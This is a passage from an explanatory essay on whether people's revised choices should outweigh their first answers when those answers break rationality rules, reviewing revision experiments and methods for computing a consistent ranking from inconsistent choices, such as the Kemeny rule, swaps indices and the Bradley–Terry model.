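Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested a shorter version that other researchers could add to the end of a survey. They recruited 500 people through Prolific, an online research platform, and studied one rule, independence. Under this rule, if you prefer one lottery to another, you should still prefer it after the same third lottery is mixed into both in the same proportion. On the revision screen, respondents chose whether to keep the rule, and whether to keep their own choices or switch to the ones the rule would make. Everyone had to decide, whereas subjects in the laboratory who did nothing kept their original answers.

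People who had selected independence changed their choices to fit it in 31% of 471 violations, and people who had selected its opposite changed their choices to fit that rule in 31% of 216. The shares who dropped the rule or left the conflict unresolved were also nearly identical. If people adjust their choices to a rule as readily as to its opposite, the adjustment is poor evidence that they agree with the rule.

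The online participants also took a ten-question test of cognitive reflection, which uses puzzles whose first answer to come to mind is often wrong. Those who scored below average were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence (36%) as to drop the rule (17%). Those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either (27% and 30%). People who changed their choices made their first click after 28 seconds, compared with 41 seconds for those who dropped the rule.

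Nielsen and Rehbeck found no relationship between test scores and revisions for the opposite rule, which suggests that less reflective people don't simply defer to whatever the screen presents as a rule. People may instead use a rule to settle choices they find difficult. One participant said that the choices that broke the rule were the ones that had troubled them most, and that they had switched them all. Nielsen and Rehbeck treat these results as correlations with no clear interpretation. Whatever the explanation, if some groups in a survey revise towards a rule more than others, revision can change how the groups compare.

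### Reanalysing the data rule by rule

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data. The original code reproduced the published figures exactly. But the original test counted every violation as an independent observation, although some students had contributed many, and it gave more weight to rules that the experiment tested more often. Bayle and colleagues therefore calculated a reconciliation rate for each person and rule, which is the share of the person's violations of that rule that they fixed by changing their lottery choices.

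With all six rules combined, people still revised towards the real rules more than towards the controls. When the rules were considered separately, this held only for transitivity and for independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule that someone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A from A and B.

The other four results don't all mean the same thing. The result for consistency, which requires the same answer when a question comes up twice, seems to reflect too little data. Subjects fixed 79% of their violations of it, but so few had selected its opposite that the control group contains only seven violations. Bayle and colleagues accept that a larger sample might show a difference. For independence, the online module had plenty of data and found no difference.

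Bayle and colleagues offer two explanations for the result on independence. People may understand the rule and reject it, which would fit earlier findings that they keep breaking it in the Allais problem, a well-known pair of choices between gambles, even after reading arguments for it. Or the rule may be too complicated for people to see that they have broken it. The reconciliation data can't distinguish these explanations, which matters to an analyst because breaking the rule reveals something about people's preferences only if they reject it knowingly.

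They then ran a preregistered replication with 451 online participants in the US, fixing the analysis before they collected the data. They tested independence of irrelevant alternatives rather than transitivity, because too few people choose the control for transitivity and then break it. They also changed the lotteries so that no answer belonged to more than one conflict, since otherwise it is unclear which answer a respondent should change.

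| | The rule | Its opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who selected it | 78% | 51% |
| Reconciliation rate | 21% | 7% |
| Reconciliation rate in the original laboratory data | 71% | 17% |

In the replication, people were again more willing to correct violations of the real rule than of a rule that makes no sense. But half the participants said yes to the nonsensical rule, which suggests that many weren't reading carefully. The reconciliation rate for the real rule also fell from 71% to 21%. A researcher who shows an online sample its conflicts should expect most of the conflicts to remain.

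Bayle and colleagues also question how much the original transitivity tests can show. In two of the three, one option was obviously the best. In one of these tests, the best option was a 40% chance of $20 and otherwise $6, which is worth $11.60 on average, and the alternatives were a sure $8 and a lottery worth $7.85 on average. A very cautious person might take the $8, but someone whose choices formed a cycle was probably not paying attention. They suggest that people would notice and correct such errors more easily than violations on the price list, where tastes for risk play a larger part. The appendix doesn't support this, since subjects corrected five of nine violations on the lotteries and 22 of 32 on the price list, though nine cases are too few to settle it. Neither kind of test resembles Tversky's gambles or the kidney patients, where each option is better on some feature and a thoughtful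 person might stand by the cycle.

### Five retirement plans and a second session

Benjamin and colleagues studied choices between more evenly matched options. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical decisions about investing for retirement. The five investment plans combined safe and risky choices at ages 35 and 50. Each student compared all ten pairs of plans in three formats, as paths through a decision tree, as two-stage lotteries, and as one-stage lotteries with the same overall odds. A student's choices in each format could contain a cycle, so three were possible per student in each session.

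The researchers invited 275 of the students back two to four weeks later, and 237 returned and repeated the whole procedure. Among those 237, cycles fell from 38.1% of the possible number at the start of the first session to 5.3% at the end of the second.

Occasional slips could produce the starting rate of 38.1%. A student with a fixed ranking and an independent 8% chance of slipping on each answer would produce a cycle in a given format 38% of the time. A student who answered at random would produce one 88% of the time, because only 120 of the 1,024 possible patterns of answers to ten yes-or-no comparisons are rankings. Many of these students may therefore have had a ranking to return to, which makes it less surprising that so many were willing to write one down.

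The number of cycles didn't fall steadily either. The average student had 1.1 cycles at the start of the first session and 0.1 at the end, then 0.8 at the start of the second and 0.2 at the end, so most of the improvement from revising was lost between sessions. Benjamin and colleagues see the drop from 1.1 to 0.8 as a sign that students had learned to take more care, since a drop also appeared among students whose second session used different amounts of money.

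Over both sessions, these students agreed to rank the options in 73% of the 591 cycles they saw. In the other 160 cases they said why they had refused:

| Reason for not ranking | Share of refusals |
|---|---|
| I don't know which option I prefer | 45.6% |
| My preferences really do go in a circle | 20.0% |
| The options are all equally good | 15.0% |
| It's too hard | 13.8% |
| Other | 5.6% |

To make circular preferences seem acceptable, the researchers told students before the first choices about a game-show winner who prefers the first prize to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. In the first session, 54% said they could imagine feeling that way about some choices. Even so, students claimed a circular preference in only 32 cases, about 5% of all the cycles they saw. Much more often, they said they didn't know what they preferred. A study without the refusal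 box would have turned all of these answers into rankings.

When students had answered the same comparison differently in two formats, they also saw both answers and were asked whether the difference made sense. They made the two answers match in 46.0% of these conflicts. When they changed an answer, the most common explanations were that they had made a mistake at first (46%) and that answering the questions had changed what they wanted (38%). When they left a conflict alone, 57% said the two situations were different enough to justify different choices.

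Across all pairs of formats, conflicts fell from 22.4% of those possible to 8.4%. One kind barely changed, going from 13.9% to 14.2%. In these conflicts, students chose differently between the same two later investments depending on whether the question first had them turn down a safe plan, and some kept doing so after repeated chances to change. This is some evidence that the students weren't just making all their answers match.

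The revised answers were also slightly more stable. They agreed across the two sessions 72.2% of the time, compared with 68.1% for the first answers and about 50% for random answers. Benjamin and colleagues estimated that revision cut the variance of the noise in students' choices by about 70% but found no systematic change in how much risk the average student would accept. If that is right, a researcher would need the revision stage to learn each person's ranking but not to estimate the average. However, the estimate depends on their statistical model and on a sample that was unusually willing to take risks.

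### Measuring the pressure to be consistent

Benjamin and colleagues consider the demand effect, in which people change answers to please the researcher, the main limitation of every method that shows people how their choices break a rule. To measure part of this effect, they used placebo prompts that asked students to reconsider pairs of answers that already agreed. Students changed these answers 1.9% of the time, compared with 46.0% for conflicting pairs.

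The comparison rules out that people change their answers whenever someone asks them to think again. It is much less informative about whether they want to look consistent, because a student who thought the researchers wanted matching answers would also leave matching pairs alone and fix the others, which is the pattern in the data. The prompts also differed in wording. For conflicting pairs, the screen said that the student had chosen one option in one question "but" the other option in another, and Benjamin and colleagues now recommend "and". They didn't use placebos for cycles, so the fall from 38.1% to 5.3% has no comparable check.

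Nielsen and Rehbeck left out placebos because they expected extra screens to tire people. Their defence against the demand effect is that subjects had picked the rules themselves, so the screen reminded them of their own view, not the experimenter's. This is a good reason to ask people about a rule before showing them that they have broken it.

Asking people about their motives doesn't help much in detecting whether they chose what they thought the experimenters wanted. Students reported doing so in 0.6% of the conflicts they revised and 2.6% of those they left alone. Benjamin and colleagues put little weight on these reports, and people may not notice or admit such influence.

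They suggest some better placebos. In their experiment, an investment kept the same letters in every format, which may have hinted that students should pick the same letters each time. Researchers could give the same label to options that differ and see whether people still pick matching labels. They could also ask people whether they want to change a revised answer back to the original. If many say yes, the first revision was probably a response to the prompt.

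Researchers can also reduce the pressure by explaining less, but then respondents may not understand the problem. Benjamin and colleagues describe an experiment in which Zachary Breig and Paul Feldman showed people some of their earlier choices about risk and let them revise, without mentioning any rule. A measure of consistency with expected utility theory, on which 1 is perfect, rose only from 0.68 to 0.76. MacCrimmon, by contrast, spent half an hour with executives, which gave them ample opportunity to understand the rules but also to work out what he thought of them.

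Neither Nielsen and Rehbeck nor Benjamin and colleagues included a group that answered the same questions again without hearing about a conflict. Repetition alone removes many cycles that come from slips. A survey could randomly assign half of the respondents with cycles to see the conflict and the other half to repeat the questions. The difference between the two groups in remaining cycles would measure the effect of pointing out the conflict.

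## Whether a revised answer deserves more weight than the first

Suppose the kidney respondent sees the cycle, thinks it over and switches from C over A to A over C. The analyst must now decide which answer is the better guide to what the respondent wants. The case for the revised answer is that the respondent gave it after learning that their three answers clash, which they had missed before. It should therefore be closer to what they would choose after thinking the whole matter through, and many economists and philosophers hold that other people should defer to such choices.

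Much of the evidence concerns rules other than transitivity, because the argument about revised choices began with one of them.

### Savage's second thoughts

At a conference in Paris in 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais put two hypothetical choices to Leonard Savage, an American statistician who was working on an axiomatic theory of choice. In the version that Savage published in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the first choice is between these gambles:

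- Gamble 1: $500,000 for certain
- Gamble 2: a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing

The other choice is between these:

- Gamble 3: an 11% chance of $500,000, otherwise nothing
- Gamble 4: a 10% chance of $2,500,000, otherwise nothing

Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, as many people do. Allais thought this reasonable, because a 1% risk of getting nothing matters a lot if you are giving up a certain fortune, and hardly at all if you will probably get nothing anyway.

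This pair of preferences violates expected utility theory. Let u be the value the person puts on each amount, with u(0) = 0. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 means that u(500,000) > 0.10 × u(2,500,000) + 0.89 × u(500,000), so 0.11 × u(500,000) > 0.10 × u(2,500,000). Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 means that 0.11 × u(500,000) < 0.10 × u(2,500,000).

Savage then rewrote the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets.

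| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Within each choice, tickets 12–100 pay the same whichever gamble you take. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, a close relative of independence, you should therefore ignore them. Both choices then depend only on whether, holding one of the first eleven tickets, you would rather have $500,000 or a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. Savage preferred the $500,000, so he kept Gamble 1, switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, and concluded that he had corrected an error. He compared himself to a car buyer who, like Tversky's, adds a radio because it looks cheap next to the car.

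Savage's revision is about the strongest case for giving a revised answer more weight. He understood the rule, and the table did not determine which choice he should change, since someone willing to gamble on the first eleven tickets would keep Gamble 4 and switch from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. But he had an unusual reason to revise, because keeping his first choices would have violated an axiom of his own theory.

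### When economists call a choice a mistake

The decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa proposed in 2010 that researchers settle such cases by asking the chooser. By his test, a choice is irrational for someone if they would regret it once it had been explained to them. Savage's first choice was irrational by this test, but the same choice would not be irrational for Allais, who would stand by it after hearing the explanation.

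The test gives the revised answer authority by definition, so the quality of the explanation matters a great deal. Gilboa himself notes that the test would count someone as rational who kept the Allais choices only because they did not follow the explanation. By the same logic, it would count someone as having been irrational if they gave up a sensible choice because of a bad argument. The psychologist Jonathan Baron rejects the approach. He thinks philosophical argument should settle what rationality requires, because a standard that depends on what people accept cannot be used to measure their biases. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* makes an argument of this kind and concludes that Allais's preferences are irrational.

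Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable*, prefer to ask whether a choice is "improvable", meaning that a planner with the same information, full knowledge of the person's goals and a perfect ability to work out the best option would choose differently. A sensible shortcut that saves effort may lead to an improvable choice without being a mistake. The analyst sets aside the choices that look improvable and defers to the rest, which economists call the welfare-relevant domain, as evidence of what the person values.

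A choice can go wrong because the person misunderstands the options or their consequences, or understands them and still fails to pick the best option. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that evidence could ever show that someone had the wrong goal. If a person knows everything about the health effects of sugary drinks and still thinks the pleasure is worth it, no further facts could correct that judgment.

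They hold that failing a test can justify setting a choice aside, but that passing it doesn't show the choice is sound. They also consider it worse to throw out a good choice than to keep a bad one. So before discarding the kidney respondent's first answer, the analyst needs some sign, beyond the revision itself, that the respondent had misread the question or overlooked something. The revised answer also has to face the same tests.

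Bernheim and colleagues ran several such tests on choices like Allais's. Most people take $23 for certain over an 80% chance of $30. When both probabilities are multiplied by 0.2, many switch to the riskier option, preferring a 16% chance of $30 to a 20% chance of $23, which violates independence. In the main experiment, which had 999 participants, some filled in a table before each choice, giving the odds and payment for every ticket colour. They chose the safer option 74% of the time when it was certain, and about 15 percentage points less often after the scaling. The gap was 15 points when the table was correct and 8 points when it contained an error, the opposite of what we would expect if people violated independence because they misunderstood the lotteries.

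So misreading the lotteries doesn't explain the pattern, although a correct table doesn't show that the person noticed the conflict between the two choices. The table also missed many errors in tasks without risk, where one option was worth more.

Reported confidence was a poor substitute. People often said they weren't confident because they couldn't know whether the lottery would pay, or because the options were almost equally good. An analyst who overturned the least confident answer in a cycle would often overturn one that the respondent didn't consider a mistake. A third method is to look for the same pattern in similar tasks without risk, where it must be an error. Under this method the scaling effect counted as a sign of improvable choices, whereas under the confidence method its absence did. Much of the resemblance between the tasks with and without risk disappeared once the researchers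 excluded people who had mixed up the two sets.

### People who hear the argument and still reject the rule

In a classic 1974 study, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would revise their choices as Savage had. They gave 29 people a version of Allais's problem, showed each of them an argument against their choice, and let them choose again. The most common pattern was still to break the sure-thing principle. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, take this as evidence against treating the principle as a standard that people break only by mistake. But Slovic and Tversky's sample was small and the choices were hypothetical.

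Stephen Humphrey and Nadia-Yasmine Kruse repeated the test in 2024 with 147 people recruited at the University of Osnabrück, who made 32 choices between lotteries and received the result of one of them. Two of the first 30 choices formed an Allais problem. Those who had broken the sure-thing principle then read Savage's argument, and those who had followed it read Allais's. Both groups also read on screen that they did not have to follow the economists' suggestions, and then made the two choices again.

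| First choices | Argument they read | Followed the principle afterwards | Broke it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87 followed the principle | Allais's | 54 | 33 |
| 60 broke it | Savage's | 32 | 28 |

The arguments changed many individual choices but barely changed the number of people who broke the principle, which was 60 beforehand and 61 afterwards. At first, the violations were split about equally between Allais's pattern and the opposite one, in which people took more risk where Allais would take less. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 matched Allais's pattern.

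Humphrey and Kruse conclude that Allais's argument was more persuasive, because 31 people moved from following the principle to Allais's pattern and only 16 moved the other way. But 87 people read Allais's argument and only 60 read Savage's. Allais's persuaded 31 of its readers (36%), and Savage's persuaded 32 (53%). Even among those who started with Allais's pattern, the figures imply that Savage's argument converted at least 38%. The data show that neither argument persuades everyone, but they don't show that Allais's was better.

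Some of the switching would have happened without any argument. If each lottery choice has the 10–18% chance of changing that Boerstler and colleagues found for controversial kidney questions, 18–30% of people would switch between following and breaking the principle just by answering both questions again. But instability can't explain why 31 of the 33 people who started breaking the principle did so in Allais's direction. Those people were responding to the reason he gave.

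A 2025 follow-up by Humphrey and Kruse also found that people stood by their violations, according to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026).

People seem less likely to revise a choice when they can find a reason for it, which could reconcile these results with Nielsen and Rehbeck's, whose subjects changed their choices to fit transitivity in 66% of violations. In Humphrey and Kruse's data, 16 people whose first choices broke the principle in the direction nobody defends later followed it, and only 2 moved the opposite way. Most of Nielsen and Rehbeck's transitivity violations were also indefensible, because they came from the price list. By contrast, many people still accept the reason for Allais's choices after reading the reply.

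Researchers have often interpreted the 2022 result more broadly. Bayle and colleagues reviewed 86 papers that cite it and found that 55 use it as evidence or motivation for treating violations as mistakes. Their reanalysis supported that interpretation for only two of the six rules.

### Letting a rule choose, before and after seeing the result

Someone who would let a person or program that obeys transitivity choose for them has, in effect, consented to analyst repair. Herweg and colleagues tested whether people would delegate in this way with 349 participants, mostly students, in Bonn. Participants decided whether to let each of four rules, called "choice assistants", choose between lotteries for them. They then made 20 choices themselves. At the end, they saw every choice that could have broken each rule, along with what the rule would have picked, and could change their choices, their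 decision about the rule, or both.

The researchers selected lotteries that give people a reason to break the rules. One set of three tested transitivity:

| Lottery | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Y | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Z | €9 | €9 | €9 |

A single draw decides what all three lotteries pay. Someone who hates missing out may choose Y over X to avoid getting €5 when they could have had €14. They may choose Z over Y to avoid getting €3 instead of €9, and then X over Z to avoid getting €9 instead of €24. In an earlier experiment with the same lotteries at half the amounts, in pounds, 21% of 100 subjects chose in this cycle.

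Herweg and colleagues classed a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting and obeying the rule, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. The table shows results for the 237 people who could see which payoffs went together.

| Rule | Let it choose at the start | Broke it at least once | Intentional, out of the clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|
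| Dominance: take the lottery with the better odds of reaching every amount | 83% | 52% | 45% |
| Transitivity | 68% | 28% | 73% |
| Consistency: treat lotteries with the same payoffs and odds alike | 54% | 40% | 75% |
| Branch independence: a payoff that both lotteries share shouldn't affect the choice | 40% | 40% | 91% |

Branch independence is the rule most like Savage's principle, and it did worst on both acceptance and later rejection.

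For transitivity, the percentages correspond to about 67 people who produced a cycle. Roughly two-thirds of them had let the rule choose for them, almost the same share as among people who never produced a cycle, so they were no less willing to delegate in principle. But once they saw what the rule would have picked, only 11 accepted the rule and changed their choices to follow it. Another 30 rejected it and kept a cycle. The remaining 26 did something in between, such as fixing their choices while rejecting the rule.

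This is the closest available test of whether people consent to repair, and it suggests that agreeing to a rule in the abstract is weak evidence of agreeing to the changes it requires. The test may still understate people's willingness to accept a repair. Changing any of the three answers would have removed the cycle, but the researchers had matched the lotteries to the rule's diagram, so the screen presented only one as the answer to change. Some people may have objected to that change but accepted another.

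The "intentional" category also includes many people who did very little. Across the four rules, there were about 167 intentional violations and 73 mistakes. In 49 of the 167, the person first accepted the rule and then dropped it. In the other 118, the person declined the rule at the start and could be counted as an intentional violator without changing anything. Declining might have meant only that they wanted to choose for themselves. Among people who had initially accepted a rule, the intentional share for transitivity fell from 73% to under half. Humphrey and Kruse object to restricting the data this way because it removes the people most likely to reject a rule on purpose. The two counts serve different purposes, and an analyst seeking to justify repairing answers should consider everyone whose answers might need repair.

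The remaining 112 participants saw the lotteries in Nielsen and Rehbeck's format, which lists each lottery's payoffs and odds separately. Here there was no visible reason for regret, yet 45% of people broke transitivity, more than before. In an earlier version of the paper, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024) sorted this group's revisions into Nielsen and Rehbeck's categories:

| Violations of transitivity by people who had accepted the rule | Bonn (42) | Nielsen and Rehbeck (41) |
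|---|---|---|
| Changed the choices to fit the rule | 0% | 66% |
| Dropped the rule | 31% | 5% |
| Left the conflict | 64% | 17% |
| Changed the choices but still broke the rule | 5% | 12% |

The rule and its diagram were the same in both studies, but the lotteries were different. The Bonn participants also saw all the relevant choices for a rule together, on a screen that didn't call them inconsistent. The experiment can't separate the effects of these differences, but it does show that the 66% revision rate is specific to one set of lotteries and one way of asking about them.

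The display had much more effect on how often people broke the rules than on whether they regarded their violations as mistakes. *The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes*, apparently an early abstract of the same experiment, reports that hiding which payoffs go together changed the number of violations. The share of people violating dominance fell from 52% to zero, because the better lottery became obvious. But among the clear cases for transitivity, the intentional share was 83% in the plain format and 73% in the others, a small difference.

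### Reasons to distrust a revision

People may revise their answers to look consistent. Humphrey and Kruse reply that people who merely wanted to please would have followed either argument equally often, but a larger share followed Savage's than Allais's. Participants may, however, have found one of the economists easier to defer to. Kruse's doctoral research provides better evidence. Some people read only the argument against their own choice and others read both arguments. The two groups switched equally often, so people don't seem to treat a single argument as an instruction.

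Another useful test is to let people revise their answers without showing them the rules. When Breig and Feldman did this, revision closed a quarter of the gap to perfect consistency with expected utility theory. Herweg and colleagues list several other experiments in which people reconsidered their choices without being taught any axioms, and overall these also moved people towards the theory. Participants in such studies cannot be deferring to a rule they have just read, though they may still guess that a second chance to answer means the first answer was wrong. The change is modest, but it is in the direction we would expect if some first answers were slips.

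Tiredness mostly has the opposite effect, making people leave their first answers alone. In Bonn, people kept their original decision about a rule in 90% of cases, but clicking through without reading would produce the same result. Herweg and colleagues point out that people in the intentional group changed their minds about the rule 29% of the time, compared with 3% in the mistake group, so some of them were paying attention. It is unclear how many of the others were just tired. A survey can avoid this problem by making respondents choose between "keep my answers" and "change them", with no default. If people could skip the screen, an unchanged answer shouldn't count as reaffirmed.

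People may also accept a rule that they don't understand, as many of Nielsen and Rehbeck's online participants may have done with independence. Researchers can address this by testing understanding. Herweg and colleagues asked comprehension questions before each stage, and Bernheim and colleagues' tables are a stricter check of this kind for lotteries. For the kidney survey, the researcher could ask the respondent to apply transitivity to three new patients before inviting them to revise anything. A respondent who gets this wrong needs a better explanation, and their revision shouldn't replace the first answer until they have had one.

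The hardest objection to answer is that the procedure creates the revised answer. Humphrey and Kruse's figures suggest how large this effect could be. Of their 147 respondents, 87 followed the principle at first and 60 broke it. If everyone had read only Savage's argument, and the 87 had kept following the principle, 28 people (19%) would have broken it at the end. If everyone had read only Allais's argument, and the 60 had kept breaking it, 93 people (63%) would have done so. A researcher could get either result by choosing which argument to show, and could honestly report it as people's considered choices.

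Going back to the first answers doesn't solve this, because the survey shaped them too. It forced a choice on every pair, in a particular order and wording, and the respondent may never have thought about any of the patients before. An analyst can test how much the revised answer depends on how the question was asked. Respondents can read the arguments on both sides, in random order, and answer again some weeks later. If the kidney respondent switches to A over C whichever answer the screen lists first, and makes the same choice a month later, the analyst has good grounds for using the revision. If the respondent changes whichever answer comes last, they probably have no settled ranking of A, B and C, and the analyst should leave the three unranked.

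## Computing a consistent ordering from inconsistent answers

An analyst who needs a full ranking and can't go back to the respondent has to compute one, but the kidney data show that the answers alone may not determine it. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A leaves the list of ten answers unchanged. A method that uses only the answers and applies the same rules to every patient therefore can't favour any of the three. It can tie them or return several equally good orders. To put one patient first, the analyst needs something else, such as more answers, a measure of how strongly the respondent held each preference, or a rule for breaking ties.

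### Overturning as few answers as possible

The simplest repair keeps as many answers as possible. For every order of the patients, the analyst counts the answers it contradicts, then picks an order with the lowest count, called a Slater order. The analyst can also draw each answer as an arrow from the chosen patient to the rejected one and look for the smallest set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycles, called a minimum feedback arc set. These arrows are the answers that the Slater order contradicts.

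Counting makes sense if slips are equally likely on every question. Suppose each answer is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. Someone whose true order contradicts k of the ten answers would have given those answers with probability

e^k × (1 − e)^(10 − k).

If e, the chance that any one answer is wrong, is 10%, each additional answer that an order contradicts makes the data nine times less likely under that order, so the orders with the fewest contradictions are the most likely. Three orders contradict only one answer. The data have a probability of 3.9% under each of them, and each has a different patient at the top.

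A program that returns a single order has to pick one of the three, and may return the first it finds. A patient could then get the kidney because they are in the first row of the spreadsheet. Listing every order with the lowest count is better, and also shows that all three put D fourth and E last.

A tie between orders that overturn the same number of answers can disappear if some comparisons were harder than others. If the respondent errs on 20% of hard comparisons and 5% of easy ones, an order that overturns one hard answer is nearly five times as likely as an order that overturns one easy answer. Response times can help show which comparisons were hard.

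Repeating the questions also helps. Suppose the respondent answers each of the three questions five times, choosing A over B all five times, B over C four times and C over A three times.

| Order | Contradicted answers about A and B | About B and C | About A and C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 |

The best order is now A, B, C, because it overturns the narrowest majority. This is the idea behind the Kemeny rule, which was designed for combining several complete rankings. It picks the order with the smallest total number of pairwise disagreements with those rankings.

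Collecting more weeks of data doesn't help with the advisor whose ranking of meeting places changes with the day. Each of her three rankings has a total of four pairwise disagreements with the other two, so the Kemeny rule always produces the same three-way tie.

Her majorities are at the limit of what can produce a cycle. The inequality that Regenwetter and colleagues tested implies that three majorities of more than two-thirds can't form a cycle if every answer comes from some ranking. So when every majority is this large, the majority choices form a ranking, which is the only Kemeny order.

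With enough data, choosing the ordering that contradicts the fewest answers can recover a person's true preference under fairly weak assumptions about errors. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, proved this for randomly drawn pairs, provided that the person picks the preferred option more than half the time. The analyst doesn't need to know the error rate, which can differ from pair to pair. The result assumes that the person has an underlying preference of the kind the analyst is looking for, and it excludes people who are indifferent across a whole region of similar options. It also concerns very large samples, so it gives little assurance when a person has answered only ten questions.

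### Why the best order can be hard to find

Five patients can be ordered in 120 ways, ten in about 3.6 million, and 20 in about 2.4 quintillion, so checking every order soon becomes impossible. Nobody knows a shortcut that works in general. The problem is NP-hard, which means that an algorithm whose running time grew only polynomially with the number of options could be adapted to solve many other problems for which most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

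The Kemeny rule is easy to apply to one or two rankings. Madarasi (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* that it is hard to apply to three, even when they split two to one on every pair of options. His proof starts from a problem already known to be hard: dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. He turns the network into three rankings, with six blocks of options for each point and one additional option for each link. Two arrangements of a point's blocks represent the two groups the point could join. A fast method for finding a best order would therefore also find a best division of the network.

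Madarasi shows that there is probably no efficient way even to confirm that a given order is a Kemeny order. *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP* (2021) shows that it is harder still, in theory, to decide whether a particular option comes first in at least one Slater order, which is what the hospital wants to know. An analyst who uses a fast approximate method on a long list therefore can't easily tell whether another order would have been better, or whether an equally good order has a different winner.

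This rarely matters for a single respondent. The analyst can first split the options into groups connected by cycles and solve each group separately, which for the kidney data leaves only the six orders of A, B and C. For larger groups, a program can find the best order for small sets of options and build up to larger sets, because the best order for the options at the top doesn't depend on how the rest are arranged. Twenty options have only about a million subsets, and few people would answer all 190 comparisons between them.

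### Choices from more than two options

Consumers choose among many things they can afford, so economists needed a repair method that wasn't limited to pairs. In *Determining All Maximal Data Subsets Consistent with Revealed Preference*, Houtman and Maks (1985) look for the largest set of purchases, made at different times and prices, that a single preference could explain. If someone could have afforded bundle 2 when they bought bundle 1, they apparently prefer bundle 1, and their algorithm draws an arrow from 1 to 2. It then finds the fewest purchases to delete so that no cycles remain.

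Suppose there are three purchases, with arrows from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 1.

1. Take purchase 1. Deleting it breaks the cycle, so the first solution is to delete 1.
2. Otherwise keep purchase 1, and replace the path through it with a direct arrow from 3 to 2. Now 2 and 3 point to each other.
3. Take purchase 2. Deleting it gives the second solution.
4. Otherwise keep purchase 2 as well, and replace the path through it with an arrow from 3 to itself. Purchase 3 must go, which gives the third solution.

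The algorithm abandons a branch as soon as it can't match the best solution so far. It returns every smallest deletion, so the analyst can see any ties.

The number of branches can grow quickly. In *Consistent subsets*, Heufer and Hjertstrand (2015) describe the original algorithm as impractical for larger data sets and propose integer programming instead. Dean and Martin translated the task into a well-studied problem that is also NP-hard but has good algorithms, and solved previously intractable cases in under a second.

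If every question has two options, deleting the fewest answers is the same as reversing the fewest. In the kidney data, any one of three changes is again enough. When people choose from larger sets, some mistakes are worse than others, but deletion counts one error whether someone picks the second-best of five patients or the worst.

Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, take this into account with their swaps index. For each candidate ranking, they count how many available options rank above the one the person chose, and average this count over all the observed choices. They pick the ranking with the lowest average, and that average is the index, so 0 means perfect consistency. On the ten kidney answers, each of the three tied orders has an average of 0.1, so the index is 0.1.

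Suppose the survey also showed A, B and C together, and the respondent picked B.

| Order | Pairwise answers contradicted | Patients above B in the three-way question | Total swaps | Answers to delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B, C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

One extra question has broken the tie, and both methods now choose B, C, A. Such a question takes little effort to add, but it doesn't show that the pairwise answer A over B was a slip, because the respondent may weigh the patients differently when seeing all three together.

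Apesteguia and Ballester prove that their method finds the true ranking if, for every two options, the person chooses the better one more often than the worse one when both are available. Any other ranking must have two neighbouring options in the wrong order. Switching them affects only choices in which the person picked one of the two while the other was available, and since the person picks the better one more often, the switch lowers the total. Repeating this eventually leads to the true ranking. Several standard models of error meet the condition, including those in which random noise affects how much a person values each option and those in which the person sometimes picks an option by accident.

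The condition can fail when people overlook options. Suppose A is the best patient, but the respondent reads A's file only 30% of the time and otherwise picks B. The respondent then chooses B 70% of the time, so the method ranks B above A, and collecting more data only makes the wrong ranking look more certain. Lu and Netzer extended the index to ordinary consumer choice and found that it recovers the true preference under some models of behaviour but not others.

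In practice, counting deletions and counting swaps usually rank people's inconsistency similarly. Apesteguia and Ballester applied both measures to an experiment in which 128 children and young adults chose from 11 sets of bundles of two goods. Seventy were perfectly consistent, and among the rest the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.97. But the measures can rank individuals differently, as when one participant needed two deletions and five swaps while another needed three of each.

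### Giving each option a score

Instead of searching through orders, an analyst can give each option a number and let the numbers determine how likely each answer is. The best-known method is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952. If A has score a and B has score b, then

P(A over B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)),

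where e is now the base of natural logarithms. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of five points gives 99.3%. The likelihood of a set of scores is the product of these probabilities over all the answers, and the analyst picks the scores that make it as large as possible. AI developers use the same formula to train models that score an AI system's outputs, which a later section discusses.

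Writing σ(x) for 1 / (1 + e^−x), the likelihood of the three answers in the cycle is

σ(a − b) × σ(b − c) × σ(c − a).

The three differences add up to zero and log σ is concave, so the product is greatest when all three differences are zero. A, B and C therefore get the same score, and the likelihood is 1/8. Scores of 1, 0 and −1, which rank them A, B, C, give a likelihood of only 0.064.

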